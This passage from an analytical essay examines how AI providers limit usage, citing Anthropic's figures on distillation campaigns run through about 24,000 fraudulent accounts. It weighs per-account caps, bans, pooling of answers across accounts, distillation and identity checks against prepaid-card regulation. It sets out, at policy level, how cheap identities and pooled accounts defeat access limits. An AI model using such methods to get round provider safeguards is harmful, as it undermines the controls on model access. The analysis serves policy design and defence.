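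Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One access reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, though it also used them for unrelated customers.

These are Anthropic's own figures and attributions. The company said it had high confidence in them, but it hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. Other US developers have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

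The three figures add up to about 16.5 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account. A busy agent could make 690 requests in a day, so an average account might not have stood out. The next table shows how many accounts the same number of exchanges would require under different limits. It uses the 30-cent price of phone verification and an invented price of $10 for a stricter check.

| Exchanges allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at 30 cents each | Cost at $10 each |
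|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,650 | $495 | $16,500 |
| About 690 | 24,000 | $7,200 | $240,000 |
| 100 | 165,000 | $49,500 | $1,650,000 |

The true costs would be higher because the table leaves out the price of the answers and of replacing banned accounts. Still, it shows why a lower limit does little while identities are cheap. A limit of 100 exchanges would frustrate ordinary customers within days, but a company developing a frontier model could easily afford $49,500.

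Banning accounts has the same weakness. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones, so each ban may have cost whoever ran them little more than the price of a new identity.

Anthropic responds mainly by identifying which accounts belong together. It has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This resembles the EU's rule on linked transactions, since a request that looks ordinary by itself can become suspicious when hundreds of accounts send similar ones. Connecting accounts this way would be much harder with unlinkable credits such as Anonymous Credit Tokens.

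The company also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it said fraudsters had exploited most often. It is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers. Anthropic didn't report how well these measures worked.

### Answers can be pooled and kept

Money on separate cards is awkward to combine. Someone with two $50 cards can buy a $100 coat only if the shop accepts both for one purchase or the card scheme lets them move money between cards. A regulator can forbid such transfers, as FinCEN did for exempt cards.

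An AI provider can't stop a person from combining answers from several accounts. Suppose a job requires 1,000 answers and each account allows 100. A person with ten accounts can put all the answers in one folder on their own computer. Blocking credit transfers between accounts doesn't prevent this, because the person combines the answers after the credit is used and without the provider's involvement.

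A long task can continue under another account even if it doesn't divide easily into parts. Models needed at least 30 million model tokens to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, but a cap of 10 million per account might not prevent this. The customer usually has the agent's files and conversation record, so they could continue with a second account when the first runs out, and then a third. Switching accounts might set the task back, because providers don't always return the model's hidden reasoning. A cap on one account is therefore weak evidence that its owner can't finish a long task.

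An AI model's answers can also remain useful after the credit that paid for them is spent. A cardholder needs more money for each new purchase, but a customer who pays an AI provider $2 to have a model write a program can run it a thousand times, or give it to a thousand people, without paying again.

This makes limits that renew every month less strict than they look. If *n* accounts each allow *a* answers a month, then after *T* months their owner can have collected

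*n* × *a* × *T*

answers. Ten accounts with 1,000 answers a month produce 120,000 in a year, although the accounts never allow more than 10,000 in any month. When the credit expires or the provider closes the accounts, the owner keeps all 120,000.

A company can also use the answers it buys to train its own model, which is called distillation. That model can then answer new questions on the company's own computers without drawing on a balance with the original provider, so the provider's limit applies only to the purchase of the training data.

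Some answers lose their value over time. Yesterday's weather forecast is useless, and a program may stop working when other software changes. Answers from an old model also become less attractive when a better one appears. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Cutting off access therefore still helps a provider, because the other side can't collect answers from later models.

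### What identity checks cost

A provider that knows who its customers are can add up a person's usage across all their accounts and enforce a single limit. It can also ban the person, which is harder to get around than losing an account that costs 30 cents to replace. Checking identity also leaves more free credit for people who want to try the service honestly.

But the checks collect sensitive information from everyone, including the great majority who only wanted one account. For cards that don't qualify for an exemption, US rules require a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and the provider must keep access to them for five years after the card's last use. An AI provider might hold the same details alongside questions about a customer's illness, marriage or employer, and anyone who stole those records would learn far more than they could from a list of purchases.

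Identity checks can also affect people they were not meant for. FinCEN's $10,000 daily limit was meant for unusually large buyers, but some shops began asking everyone who bought a prepaid card for personal details, occasionally including driver's licence and social security numbers. FinCEN explained in 2016 that it had never intended this.

People without suitable documents may lose access altogether. When FinCEN proposed its rule, some businesses warned that it would stigmatise people with little or no access to banks. They were partly worried about their own costs, but FinCEN itself described seasonal and migrant workers who rely on payroll cards because they can't easily use a bank. An AI provider that required a passport would exclude some of the same people, who may need free help with translation or official forms more than most.

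The prepaid-product company epay welcomed the EU's decision to keep an exemption for cards of up to €150. The European Commission had originally wanted buyers to provide extensive personal data even when the risk was low, and epay argued that this would have compromised their privacy. The company has an interest in selling cards without paperwork, but the privacy concern doesn't depend on that interest.

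A graduated system avoids some of these drawbacks. As with prepaid cards, an AI provider could offer a small allowance without asking for a name, and require identity documents only for larger amounts or for the few capabilities it considers most worrying. Small allowances would still add up across many accounts, so the provider would have to set the limit low enough that collecting a dangerous amount became too expensive, yet high enough for an ordinary person's needs. When an identity costs 30 cents, there may be no amount that meets both conditions.

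Even perfect identity checks limit individuals rather than groups. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with one genuine account that allows 1,000 answers a month. Together they can collect a million answers a month and reach 16.5 million in less than a year and a half, without using any false names. Most companies that pool their employees' work like this are doing nothing wrong. To stop the few that are, a provider would need to limit the whole company's use or look at what the answers are for.
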